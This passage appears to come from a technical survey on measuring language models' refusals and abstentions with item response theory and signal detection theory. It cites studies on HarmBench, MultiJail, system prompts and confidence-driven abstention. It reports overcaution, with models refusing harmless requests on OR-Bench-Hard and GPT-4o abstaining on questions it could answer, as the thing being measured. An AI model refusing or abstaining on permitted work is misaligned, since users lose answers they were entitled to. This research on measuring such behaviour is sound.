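Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern for over-refusal in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They collected one response per item from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total, using temperature zero, the least random setting. They fitted the two-parameter equation to each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the abilities of the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47 percent of the variance in these abilities, two explained 69 percent and three 77 percent.

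The three factors were named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness is the closest to willingness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. Both correlate negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful.

These negative correlations are better evidence of a disposition than a high correlation between two refusal tests would be. A model that is good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones should do well on all three benchmarks, so if models differed mainly in that skill, the correlations would all be positive. A model that just refuses more often will score higher on HarmBench and lower on OR-Bench-Hard. These models seem to differ more in how readily they refuse than in how well they tell the two kinds of request apart. Because of the negative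 correlations, averaging the three scores cancels much of what they have in common.

The number of factors is less certain. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted multidimensional IRT directly to the individual responses and tested its predictions on models they had left out. A second trait improved the log-likelihood by 14,718, a third by another 6,794 and a fourth by another 2,286, but the BIC was best with two traits. They consider "at least two" well supported and use three for description. The direct fit estimates up to about 25,000 parameters from 134 rows. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) also caution, in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, that AI benchmark data often depart from the conditions of human testing.

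### Whether HarmBench measures one trait

If refusal is a single disposition, it should show up most clearly within one refusal benchmark. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, looked for it in the scores of 81 models on HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. Four of the leaderboard's datasets seemed likely to measure it. Nearly every model passed nearly every item on three of these, which left too little variation to analyze. The fourth, HarmBench, had an average pass rate of 67 percent.

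The version of HarmBench that Stewart and colleagues analyzed has 199 direct requests for something harmful, 99 requests placed in a longer context, and 100 requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics. They compared models with one trait to a confirmatory model with a separate trait for each of these three kinds of request, hiding 20 percent of the responses and predicting them from the rest. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the fitted model gave to the actual response. The best one-trait model had a log-loss of 0.322 and the three-trait model 0.258, which raises the typical (geometric mean) probability from 0.72 to 0.77. The three-trait model predicted better in all five of the random splits they tried.

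The direct and contextual traits correlated at 0.785, but the copyright trait correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a song depends mostly on whether it memorized the words in training. If so, a model can pass these items because it lacks ability, as on WMDP. Ai2 independently found the same division in HarmBench, where the copyright questions were more closely related to general reasoning and the rest to safety.

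When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, using two traits instead of one still reduced log-loss from 0.293 to 0.278, so copyright does not fully explain the improvement. The reduction was small but appeared in every split. They don't take it as proof of two separate dispositions, and it could also come from something like differences in how well models follow long prompts.

Spagliardi and colleagues fitted one trait to HarmBench and five other benchmarks, and in every case it ranked the models almost exactly as their average scores did (rank correlations of at least 0.97). This agreement doesn't justify using a single trait, because a single trait will tend to follow the average even if the average mixes several things.

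The mixture can also create misleading differences between developers. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, using a method from educational testing for finding items on which equally able groups perform differently. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated refusal trait and compared the two developers' odds of passing each item within each band. For example, if 8 of 10 OpenAI models in a band passed an item and 2 of 4 Anthropic models did, the odds would be 4 to 1 and 1 to 1, a ratio of 4. They pooled the ratios across bands and flagged an item if its pooled ratio was more extreme than nearly anything in 5,000 simulated datasets with no developer differences.

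Stewart and colleagues flagged 13 items for differences between OpenAI and Anthropic models when they matched models on one overall trait, but only 1 when they matched them separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests. Two models can get the same overall score by refusing different kinds of request, and matching on a single trait makes this look like quirks of individual items. But Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that the separate traits could also have absorbed real differences between the developers, so the drop from 13 to 1 doesn't show that OpenAI and Anthropic models refuse in the same way.

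### Why MultiJail looks one-dimensional

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about another benchmark, MultiJail, which has 315 harmful prompts in each of 10 languages and covers 18 categories of harm. They ran 61 model configurations on it ten times each and computed the eigenvalues of the correlations between items, which measure how much variance each component captures. The largest eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second largest, above their threshold of 3, so they concluded that models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through one shared mechanism.

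Part of the difference from HarmBench is probably content, because none of MultiJail's 18 categories is copyright. The different tests also explain part of it. Zhang and colleagues used a ratio of eigenvalues to check whether one component dominates, while Stewart and colleagues asked whether additional traits improve predictions. One component can dominate even when additional traits improve predictions. If we treat Stewart and colleagues' three HarmBench traits as three scores with the reported correlations, the eigenvalues are about 2.24, 0.57 and 0.19. The largest is 3.9 times the second, so the scores would count as one-dimensional by Zhang and colleagues' rule.

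Random variation between responses can hide a dominant trait when each prompt is run only once. Zhang and colleagues simulated data with a single true trait and found that the first component captured 24 percent of the variance with one response per prompt and 73 percent with ten.

The choice of models may also have helped produce a single dominant component. The 61 configurations come from 16 base models, each run at up to four sampling settings, and these settings barely changed a model's estimated trait. Sixteen of the configurations are versions of Grok, whose failure rates ranged from 5.3 to 28.1 percent, compared with 2.3 to 11.8 percent for the rest. A large gap between some Grok models and everything else would by itself produce one dominant component. Zhang and colleagues refitted their IRT model to the 16 base models and got almost the same ranking, but a stable ranking doesn't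 show how many dimensions there are. On a second multilingual benchmark, XSafety, the ratio was only 3.31, and they call the case for one dimension borderline.

Results on HarmBench and MultiJail are compatible with a broad tendency to refuse, plus smaller tendencies specific to certain kinds of request. The broad tendency is enough for a rough ranking of models, but an analyst who wants to know whether a model will refuse a particular kind of request should separately estimate the tendency specific to that kind.

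### Claudiness

Dispositions might also show up in scores on capability benchmarks, which aren't designed to measure them. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, examines the variation in such scores that remains after removing the main component. Epoch AI took benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, used similar models' scores to fill in missing ones, and ran a principal component analysis. The first component accounted for about half of the variance and gave positive weight to all the leading benchmarks.

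The second component had its largest positive weights on tests of extended work with software, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35). It had negative weights on the video test VideoMME (−0.35), the vision test VPCT (−0.28) and the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath (−0.26). Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five with the lowest values were all from OpenAI, so a name based on distance from OpenAI's models would have fit about as well.

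This looks more like a profile of skills than a disposition. Models have little reason to decline a video question or a mathematics problem, and Epoch AI attributes the pattern to Anthropic's focus on coding agents rather than advanced mathematics. Agentic capabilities also form a separate axis in the four-axis index, defined by benchmarks with long tasks. But long tasks require persistence as well as skill, and a model that gives up early gets the same zero as one that doesn't know how to continue. An evaluator could test whether persistence contributes to Claude's advantage by telling models to keep working, or giving them a reason to, and checking whether the advantage shrinks.

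The component also supports only tentative conclusions. It was only borderline significant when Epoch AI compared it with random data, and filling in missing scores from similar models may have made models in the same family look more alike than they are. The negative weights come partly from the method. Principal components must be orthogonal, and the first has nearly all positive weights, so the second must have mixed signs. Claude's apparent weakness at vision and mathematics is relative to its general level.

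### Shared dispositions and factor names

Factors describe differences between models, so these methods can't detect a disposition that every model has to the same degree. In the chemistry example, lowering every model's willingness by 1 would make all of them less likely to answer hazardous questions. A model fitted with unchanged willingness and harder hazardous questions, with b = 1 rather than 0, would fit the data equally well. Software that sets the average of each trait to zero will always report the change as harder questions.

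The clearest cases of a shared disposition may be dropped before the analysis. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed 188 items that had no valid responses or on which all the models behaved alike, which would include any request that every model refused. Stewart and colleagues had to set aside three datasets with average pass rates of 92 to 94 percent. Adding models without refusal training would make the disposition vary between models, so a factor could capture it.

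The choice of models affects capability factors in the same way. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* points out that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any test, while rankings may differ more between benchmarks that cover only recent models.

The other limit is that people name factors by looking at the loadings. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe their factor names as summaries of loading patterns. In an online summary, also titled *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), they say that they "eyeballed carefully" and that the names need more validation. Their "truthfulness" factor is based on two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, but Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests.

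Their three factors also correspond to how they scored the responses. Language models judged the responses for all four benchmarks that load on the refusal factor. AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which define the contextual harm factor, are the only two benchmarks they scored by searching for fixed phrases. A classifier scored Do-Not-Answer, and a measure of textual similarity scored TruthfulQA. The contextual harm factor could therefore partly reflect a tendency to use those fixed phrases. Rescoring AdvBench and Health-ORSC with a language model would show whether the factor remains.

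## Modeling the decision to answer as a separate step

If the analyst has recorded declines as a separate category, they can calculate how often each language model attempted an item and how often its attempts succeeded, and do not need to infer willingness from a pattern of passes and fails. A two-step model gives each of these rates its own equation.

In the first step, a language model with willingness ω (omega) attempts an item with probability

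π = σ(ω − γ),

where γ (gamma) measures how strongly the item tends to draw a decline. If the language model makes an attempt, it succeeds with the probability from ordinary item response theory,

p = σ(a(θ − b)).

Each response then has one of three outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Decline | 1 − π |
| Right | πp |
| Wrong | π(1 − p) |

The equations multiply π by p, so extra willingness can't make up for a lack of ability, although it could when the traits were added together. With a = 1 and b = γ = 0, the strong but reluctant model (θ = 2, ω = −1) answers correctly 24 percent of the time, wrongly 3 percent of the time, and otherwise declines. The weak but eager model (θ = 0, ω = 1) is right 37 percent of the time and wrong equally often.

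### Fitting Model B by hand

Model B declined 50 of its 100 items, got 45 right and got 5 wrong. If all the items have the same properties, the likelihood of these results is

(1 − π)⁵⁰ × (πp)⁴⁵ × (π(1 − p))⁵ = [π⁵⁰(1 − π)⁵⁰] × [p⁴⁵(1 − p)⁵].

The first bracket depends only on π and is largest at π = 50/100 = 0.5, while the second depends only on p and is largest at p = 45/50 = 0.9. We get the traits by reversing σ with ln(x / (1 − x)). With a = 1 and b = γ = 0, B's willingness is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 and its ability is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. Model A, which attempted everything and got 45 right, has an ability of ln(0.45/0.55) = −0.20. B's ability would also be −0.20 if the analyst counted its declines as wrong.

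Model B made only 50 attempts, so its ability is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from about 1.3 to 3.1, or 0.78 to 0.96 in terms of p. Model A never declined, so the likelihood keeps rising as ω rises, and no finite value of ω maximizes it.

Analysts deal with this by fitting many language models together and assuming a joint distribution for their traits. This distribution is usually bivariate normal, with means of 0 and correlation ρ (rho) between θ and ω. Analysts set the variance of θ to 1 and estimate the variance of ω from the data. The likelihood of one language model's results is the product of the outcome probabilities across its items, averaged over the joint distribution of θ and ω. Very high values of ω are rare in this distribution, so A's estimate stays finite.

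The fitted model also predicts how B would have done on the items it declined. B's predicted total is 90 right only if those items were as difficult as the others. Suppose instead that other language models attempted the declined items and did worse on them, so that b = 2 for those items and 0 for the rest. B's chance of success on each declined item is then σ(2.20 − 2), or 0.55, and its predicted total falls to about 72.

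The two-step model can narrow the worst-case bounds of 45 and 95 because it assumes that declining an item is unrelated to whether the answer would have been right, once it accounts for the traits and the item's properties. Without this assumption, B's successes on the items it attempted would not show how it would do on the others.

### Skipped questions in human tests

The two-step model comes from research on people who skip test questions. Holman and Glas (2005), in *Modelling non-ignorable missing data mechanisms with item response theory models*, proposed a way to assess whether missing answers can safely be left out and to correct the estimates if not. They tried it on simulated data and a medical disability scale. As Pohl and Becker (2020) describe in *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions*, the analyst fits one IRT model to the answers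 and another to a table with 1 for each omitted item and 0 for each answered one. The second model's trait is a propensity to omit items, which is willingness with the sign reversed. This method assumes that a single propensity accounts for omissions throughout the test, which is doubtful for language models if refusals on HarmBench reflect several traits.

De Boeck and Partchev (2012), in *IRTrees*, present the same idea as a decision tree. The test-taker first either omits the item or answers it, and an answer is then either right or wrong. To fit the tree, the analyst splits each response into two parts, coding a right answer as (1, 1), a wrong answer as (1, 0), and an omission as (0, blank). Ordinary software for logistic regression with random effects can then estimate both traits and their correlation, but it can't estimate item discriminations, so *a* has to be the same for every item.

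The tree also lets the analyst test whether the two steps need separate traits. De Boeck and Partchev fitted trees to 316 people's answers to 24 questions about verbal aggression. The options were "no", "perhaps" and "yes", which researchers usually treat as points on one scale. A model with two traits, one for moving away from "no" and the other for choosing "yes" over "perhaps", fitted clearly better than a model with one, and the two traits had a correlation of only 0.39. An analyst could run the same comparison on language models' declines and wrong answers. If the one-trait model fitted just as well, there would be little reason to estimate willingness separately.

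People leave some test items blank because they choose to skip them and others because they never reach them. Debeer, Janssen and De Boeck (2017), in *Modeling Skipped and Not-Reached Items Using IRTrees*, use a tree to distinguish the two cases. An AI agent that runs out of time or tokens also leaves tasks unfinished, and an analyst who codes these as declines will underestimate its willingness. *An IRT-based Model for Omitted and Not-reached Items* (2019) presents a model in which each earlier omission makes the next more likely. This could be useful when an evaluator asks many questions in one conversation, because an early refusal stays in the context and may influence later responses.

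Tutz (2020) explains in *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models* that the parameters of a later step have meaning only for those who passed the earlier ones. In the problem (√49 − 9)³, subtracting 9 from 7 is easy, but a student who can't find the square root never reaches that step. In the two-step model, b is likewise the difficulty of an item for language models that attempt it. An item that only the strongest models attempt won't necessarily look easy, because their abilities are also estimated from other items.

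### What the correlation does

The correlation ρ determines how much declining to answer affects the estimate of a language model's ability. Suppose a model whose willingness is one standard deviation below average has attempted only five items (each with a = 1 and b = 0) and got four right. If ρ is 0, its most probable ability is 0.68. If ρ is 0.6, reluctant models tend to be weak, and the estimate falls to 0.20. If ρ is −0.6, the estimate rises to 0.89. With 500 attempts and 400 right answers, the estimate would be between 1.35 and 1.37 in all three cases. The correlation therefore matters most for models that decline almost every item.

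The correlation ρ could be positive if newer language models are both more capable and less prone to needless refusals, or negative if developers put the most safety training into their strongest models. A positive ρ would not show that ability itself makes models willing. In *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses* (2014), the probability of answering depends directly on ability as well as on a separate propensity. We can write that as π = σ(ω + cθ − γ). If c is the same for every item, ω + cθ is equivalent to a single willingness trait that correlates with ability, so adding the direct effect doesn't change the model's predictions.

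An analyst can ignore declines if ρ is 0 and the independence assumption holds. The likelihood then splits in two, as it did for Model B, and the part about declining contains no information about ability, so fitting IRT to the attempted items alone gives the same ability estimates as the full model. Pohl and Becker, citing Holman and Glas, write that ignoring omissions is a good alternative if the absolute value of the correlation is below about 0.3.

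Even when the correlation is larger, modeling omissions may not change ability estimates much compared with ignoring them. Pohl and Becker analyzed the answers of 2,616 Italian students to 22 mathematics items from the 2012 PISA tests, where students had omitted 11.7 percent of the items. The correlation between ability and the propensity to omit was −0.605, so weaker students tended to skip more. Estimated average ability was 0.145 with the two-trait model, 0.167 when they ignored omissions and −0.052 when they counted them as wrong. The choice of method mattered most for students who had skipped many items. Language models can decline far more than 11.7 percent of a benchmark, so ignoring declines could bias their ability estimates more.

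### Refusal and abstention as separate branches

So far the tree has treated all declines alike. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) does the same when it uses "abstention" both for a lack of knowledge and for refusals over potential harm. A single ω would then mix two tendencies that may have little to do with each other. Adding a fork separates them. A language model first refuses or goes on, with probability π_R of going on. It then abstains or attempts an answer, with probability π_A of attempting one. Each step has its own trait and its own item parameter:

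π_R = σ(ω_R − γ_R) and π_A = σ(ω_A − γ_A).

Suppose 30 of Model B's 50 declines were refusals and 20 were abstentions.

| Outcome | Probability | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 − π_R | 30 |
| Abstention | π_R(1 − π_A) | 20 |
| Right | π_R π_A p | 45 |
| Wrong | π_R π_A (1 − p) | 5 |

B passed the first fork on 70 of 100 items, so π_R is 0.70. It attempted 50 of those 70, so π_A is about 0.71. Its success rate among attempts is still 0.9. The joint distribution now covers three traits and their three pairwise correlations.

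The forks can go in either order, since both trees reproduce B's counts exactly. With abstention first, π_A would be 0.80 and π_R would be 50/80, or about 0.63. Calcagnì, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *A psychometric modeling approach to fuzzy rating data*, say that the choice of tree depends mainly on the researcher's hypotheses. Putting refusal first makes sense if a policy or a filter stops the response before the language model works on the answer. A refused item then has to be left blank at the second fork, because we can't observe whether the model would have abstained.

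Some evidence from inside language models suggests that the two kinds of decline are related but distinct. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for directions in a model's internal activations that control whether it abstains, using ambiguous questions, questions beyond its knowledge and questions about human values. Each type had such a direction, and the directions overlapped only partly. The experiments covered just two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Also, the correlation between ω_R and ω_A measures whether models that refuse more also abstain more, and overlap inside one model doesn't show that they do.

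ω_A may also be a mixture. Luby, Mazumder and Junker (2019), in *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior*, studied fingerprint examiners who could answer "inconclusive", which they did in 4,907 of 17,121 responses. Luby and colleagues point out that the traits in their tree models are tendencies toward one decision or another and no longer represent proficiency. An examiner who often answers "inconclusive" could be cautious or could be bad at reading smudged prints. A language model that often abstains could likewise be cautious or ignorant.

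### Declining when confidence is low

In a rival account, a language model works out an answer, estimates how likely it is to be right, and declines if the estimate is below a threshold. A more willing language model has a lower threshold. Declining therefore depends on the answer the language model would have given, a dependence that the two-step model rules out.

Suppose Model B's confidence is 0.9 on 50 items and 0.3 on the other 50, and both figures match its actual accuracy. With a threshold of 0.6, it answers the first 50 and gets 45 right. If it had to answer everything, it would get another 15 right, for 60 in total. The two-step model predicts 90 when all items are treated as alike.

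The two-step model can account for some of this. If confidence depended only on how far a language model's ability exceeded the item's difficulty, the declined items would have a high b and a high γ, and the high b could be estimated from other language models' attempts. But two language models with the same θ may have learned different obscure facts. If each declines questions about the facts it didn't learn, its declines carry information about its answers that θ and b do not capture.

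Pohl and Becker measured how much this matters in simulations with 3,000 test-takers, 32 items and about 30 percent of responses missing. The table shows the error in estimated average ability, in standard deviations of true ability.

| Who omitted what | Count as wrong | Ignore | Two-trait model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a high propensity to omit | −0.93 | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| 45% of would-be wrong answers, 15% of right ones | −0.38 | +0.45 | +0.44 |
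| 60% of would-be wrong answers, no right ones | 0.00 | +0.96 | +0.93 |

When omissions depended on the answer itself, the two-trait model was hardly better than ignoring the omissions. Counting omissions as wrong worked only when every omitted answer would have been wrong. Measures of fit were almost no help in identifying which situation had produced the data.

### An experiment on confidence

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models decline in this way. They turned questions from the factual test SimpleQA into multiple-choice items and made each model answer 1,000 of them with no option to abstain. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen option, rescaled to match how often such answers were right. They then asked the same questions with abstention as a fifth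 option.

GPT-4o got 63.7 percent right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it did so 56.6 percent of the time, got 30.0 percent right and got 13.4 percent wrong. Kumaran and colleagues modeled the probability of abstaining as

P(abstain) = σ((T − C) / τ),

where C is the confidence from the first round and τ (tau) sets how gradual the change is around the threshold. (Their regression also included the difficulty of the question, which made little difference.) For GPT-4o, T was about 0.77 and τ about 0.2. It would therefore abstain about 62 percent of the time at a confidence of 0.67 and 38 percent at 0.87. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of question difficulty or any other alternative they tried.

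This is good evidence that confidence matters, but GPT-4o was far from following a strict rule. Confidence alone gave a pseudo-R² of only 0.106, where 0 would mean it explained nothing. GPT-4o was right on 69.1 percent of the questions it chose to answer, only 5.4 points above its accuracy on all questions. If it did equally well on those questions in the first round, it must have got about 60 percent of the others right before it abstained on them. The independence assumption would have been wrong here, but not badly.

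The threshold also depends partly on the prompt, which included a warning that some questions might have no correct option and advice to be cautious, although every question had a correct option. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that adding an "Unknown" option sharply increased abstention in every language model tested. When the option was removed, the models correctly answered most of the questions they had abstained on.

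To test whether confidence affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activations of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They took the difference between its average activations on 25 questions where it was confident and 25 where it was not, then added or subtracted that difference while the model responded to 500 new questions. The model abstained on 66.5 percent of questions when pushed hardest toward low confidence and on 7.0 percent when pushed hardest toward high confidence. They estimated that 67 percent of the effect came from changes in confidence and 26 percent from changes in how the model acted on a given level of confidence.

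The evidence for that split is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect. Kumaran and colleagues picked the confident and unconfident questions by subtracting the probability of abstaining from the probability of the best answer, so the direction they found could partly be a direction for abstaining. They measured the change in confidence with a similar subtraction, and that measure therefore overlaps with the behavior it is supposed to explain.

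Language models also differ in their thresholds. On the same 1,000 questions, the four language models in the main analysis abstained between 27 and 82 percent of the time, while Llama 3.1 70B, which Kumaran and colleagues left out, abstained only 4 percent of the time. In another round, GPT-4o remained cautious even when the prompt stated the confidence below which it should abstain. When it was told to answer if it was more than about 46 percent confident, it still abstained half the time at 80 percent confidence, according to the fitted equation. A confidence model for several language models therefore needs a separate threshold for each, just as the two-step model needs a separate ω.

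### Doubt about the answer and doubt about the question

A single confidence threshold may still be too simple, because a language model can be uncertain about its answer or about the question itself. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) examined whether the same signal reflects both kinds of uncertainty. Wagner gave five language models with 2 to 14 billion parameters up to 300 questions each from the SelfAware benchmark, half of which have no definite answer. The questions fell into three groups: answerable ones the model got right, answerable ones it got wrong, and unanswerable ones.

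Wagner compared two kinds of signal. One was the model's output confidence, based on the probabilities of the words it produced. The other came from a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations from before it answered. He measured each by AUROC, the probability that a signal ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is chance.

Output confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well (0.64 to 0.84), but hardly separated answerable from unanswerable questions (0.54 to 0.67). The internal signal separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly (0.97 to 0.99). Its answerability scores were similar for questions a model got right and questions it got wrong. For Gemma 2 2B, the average score was 0.90 for right answers, 0.86 for wrong ones and −0.90 for unanswerable questions.

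Much of the near-perfect result is due to the benchmark. A classifier using only which words appeared in the question reached 0.87, because SelfAware's unanswerable questions cover different subjects from its answerable ones. Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a set of real Reddit questions, some of which rest on a false assumption. The internal signal fell to 0.69–0.73, compared with 0.59 for the words alone and 0.50–0.58 for output confidence. The two kinds of doubt still look distinct, but the signal for doubt about the question is moderate.

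Telling a model to check for false assumptions did not substitute for that signal. With this instruction, Llama 3.1 8B challenged 74 percent of the false assumptions but also 57 percent of the sound questions. When Wagner used the internal signal to choose which questions got the instruction, the model challenged 42 percent of the false assumptions and 14 percent of the sound questions.

He also tested a policy of answering only when both signals passed their thresholds. The same Llama model gave only 16 correct answers, and this policy kept 12 of them (75 percent) while meeting set limits on wrong answers and on answers to unanswerable questions. A threshold on output confidence alone kept 5 (31 percent), and a formula that merged the two signals into one score kept 13.

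The most useful result for the two-step model is that doubt about the question was nearly unrelated to whether the answer would have been right. Declines caused by this doubt should roughly satisfy the independence assumption, while declines caused by doubt about the answer should violate it. An analyst could therefore split declines by the reason the language model gave and use a confidence threshold only for doubts about the answer. This remains to be tested, because Wagner measured signals and not the causes of the models' own declines.

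### Applications to language models

No published study seems to fit the full two-step model, with separate correlated traits for ability and willingness, to language models' benchmark results. The closest in form is *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025), in which Wachter, Radloff and colleagues gave 105 political prompts to six language models: GPT-3.5, a small Llama model, and left-leaning and right-leaning versions of each that the researchers had trained. One IRT equation described whether a model declined to take a position, and a second described how far its answers leaned left or right.

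Wachter and colleagues found that the unmodified models often avoided the question instead of showing a political bias. A test that forces an answer would have missed this. But their second step measures attitudes, which have no right answer, and they describe the trait in both steps as ideological bias. They collected 105 responses per prompt from each model, but they tested only six language models, which is very few for estimating a correlation between traits.

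Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, address ability more directly. They let 16 language models answer or decline factual questions, then asked the declined questions again and told the models to answer all of them. For each model, they assumed that the tendency to decline and the tendency to be wrong follow a bivariate normal distribution across questions, and estimated the correlation between them. For example, Model B might get 20 of its 50 declined questions right on the second pass.

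| | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Declined on the first pass | 30 | 20 |
| Answered on the first pass | 5 | 45 |

The correlation that fits these counts is about 0.76. If B had got 45 of the 50 right, the correlation would be 0, as the independence assumption implies when all the items are alike. This correlation is different from ρ, which measures how ability and willingness are related across language models. B could decline exactly the questions it would get wrong even if ρ were 0.

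A positive correlation doesn't by itself refute the two-step model, because B might have declined the harder items, which the model allows for. The analyst would need to check whether B does worse on declined items than their difficulty predicts. The second pass also has to produce earnest attempts, but a language model that has to answer may guess.

More often, researchers fit IRT to tables that don't record whether a model declined to answer. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), for example, fits three IRT models to 53 matrices that contain only ones and zeros.

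## Separating judgment from readiness to decline

A model can have a high refusal rate because it is reluctant or because it is good at spotting harmful requests. Suppose half the requests on a test are harmful, and two models each refuse half of the requests. One refuses exactly the harmful ones and the other refuses at random. The two-step model would estimate about the same willingness for both, because its estimate depends on how many items a model declined, not which ones.

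An analyst can tell these models apart with signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study perception, if someone has labeled each item in advance as one that a model should decline or should answer. *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* (2026) gives the example of a person in a dark room who presses a button on seeing a faint light. When the experimenter starts fining the person for every missed light, the person presses more often, whether or not there is a light. The person has become readier to press but no better at telling light from darkness.

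### Sensitivity and criterion

For refusals, the items a model should decline take the place of the light. The hit rate H is the share of these items that the model declines. The false-alarm rate FA is the share of should-answer items that it declines.

The theory assumes that every item gives the model some amount of evidence for declining, and that the model declines when the evidence exceeds a threshold. In the simplest version, which *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) summarizes, the evidence has a normal distribution for each kind of item, with the same spread for both. Let the spread be 1, the two averages d′/2 and −d′/2, and the threshold c. Then

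H = Φ(d′/2 − c) and FA = Φ(−d′/2 − c),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With z as the inverse of Φ, solving for the two unknowns gives

d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)].

The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the two kinds of item on the evidence scale, and the criterion c is the amount of evidence above which the model declines. At c = 0 the model makes both kinds of error at the same rate, and a negative c means it is biased toward declining.

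| | H | FA | z(H) | z(FA) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate model | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.28 | −0.84 | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Strict model | 0.97 | 0.42 | 1.88 | −0.20 | 2.08 | −0.84 |

The strict model refuses twice as many harmless requests as the moderate one, but it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones about as well. If the moderate model lowered its threshold to −0.84, it would refuse 97 percent of the harmful requests and 41 percent of the harmless ones. A benchmark with only harmful requests would rank the strict model higher, and one that averaged accuracy over both kinds would rank it lower (77.5 against 85 percent). Neither ranking would show that the two models differ almost entirely in their thresholds.

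The criterion is similar to the willingness ω of the two-step model, since a higher value of either makes an AI model more likely to attempt any item. But signal detection theory uses the labels and lets the gap between the two kinds of item vary between AI models, whereas in the two-step model each item's tendency to draw a decline, γ, is the same for every AI model.

### What the two numbers measure

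Sensitivity does not measure a model's ability to do the requested task. A model that refuses every request for a working computer virus and answers every harmless question has a very high d′, whether or not it could write a virus. To measure that ability, an evaluator would need the model to make earnest attempts at the requests it refused.

The meaning of d′ also depends on what the analyst treats as the signal. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse each request, then gave them the request in a fresh conversation. A hit was a correctly predicted refusal, so d′ measured how well the models could predict their own behavior. Llama 3.1 405B had a higher d′ than GPT-5.2 (3.29 against 2.40) but made fewer correct predictions (80.0 against 88.9 percent), because it predicted refusal far too often (its criterion was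 −0.86).

The criterion isn't purely a measure of willingness, either. A system prompt warning that many users are criminals could make a model rate every request as more dangerous, or it could leave the ratings unchanged and make the model decline at lower ratings. Either change would lower c. Animal researchers face the same problem. *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts* (2025) points out that a simple two-choice task can't show whether a shift in an animal's responses came from its perception or its decision rule.

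### System prompts

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested the effects of changing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's request. They wrote 72 system prompts in eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each family had three levels of detail, with three wordings at each level. Ten open-weight models responded to 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt. Three proprietary models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, responded to only 28 to 30 requests.

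The average criterion was 0.302 for prompts that put refusing first and 0.553 for prompts that put answering first, and the difference had the same direction in all 13 models. For a model with a sensitivity (d′) of 2.4, which is about average, switching from answering first to refusing first would raise refusals from 74 to 82 percent of unsafe requests and from 4 to 7 percent of safe ones. More detailed prompts also lowered the criterion, from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.363 for those that added a fallback rule for uncertain cases, while sensitivity hardly changed (2.36 to 2.41).

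Of the variance that other factors left unexplained, prompt family accounted for 28.6 percent in c but only 8.0 percent in d′. These percentages probably exaggerate the contrast, because d′ has twice the sampling error of c. Both are calculated from the same two z-scores, but c is half their sum and d′ is their full difference. Average d′ did differ between some families, with 2.25 for prompts about having enough evidence and 2.46 for prompts about answering directly. The consistency across models is more convincing. Every model became readier to refuse when the prompt put refusal first, whereas the same prompt could raise d′ in one model and lower it in another.

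The criterion also depends on what counts as a refusal. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted clarifying questions and safe alternatives as non-refusals. Suppose a new prompt leads the moderate model to replace a third of its refusals with safe alternatives. H falls to 0.60 and FA to 0.13, so c rises from −0.22 to 0.43 and d′ falls to 1.36. The model would seem much more willing to comply and worse at judging requests, although it hasn't given any more harmful help. Gupta and Tanwisuth's automated judge agreed with a human rater on 72 of 105 responses, but it recognized only 5 of the 27 that the rater considered safe help. Gondil found that the definition of refusal could reverse a ranking. When partial refusals no longer counted as refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 56.8 percent, below Llama's 79.7.

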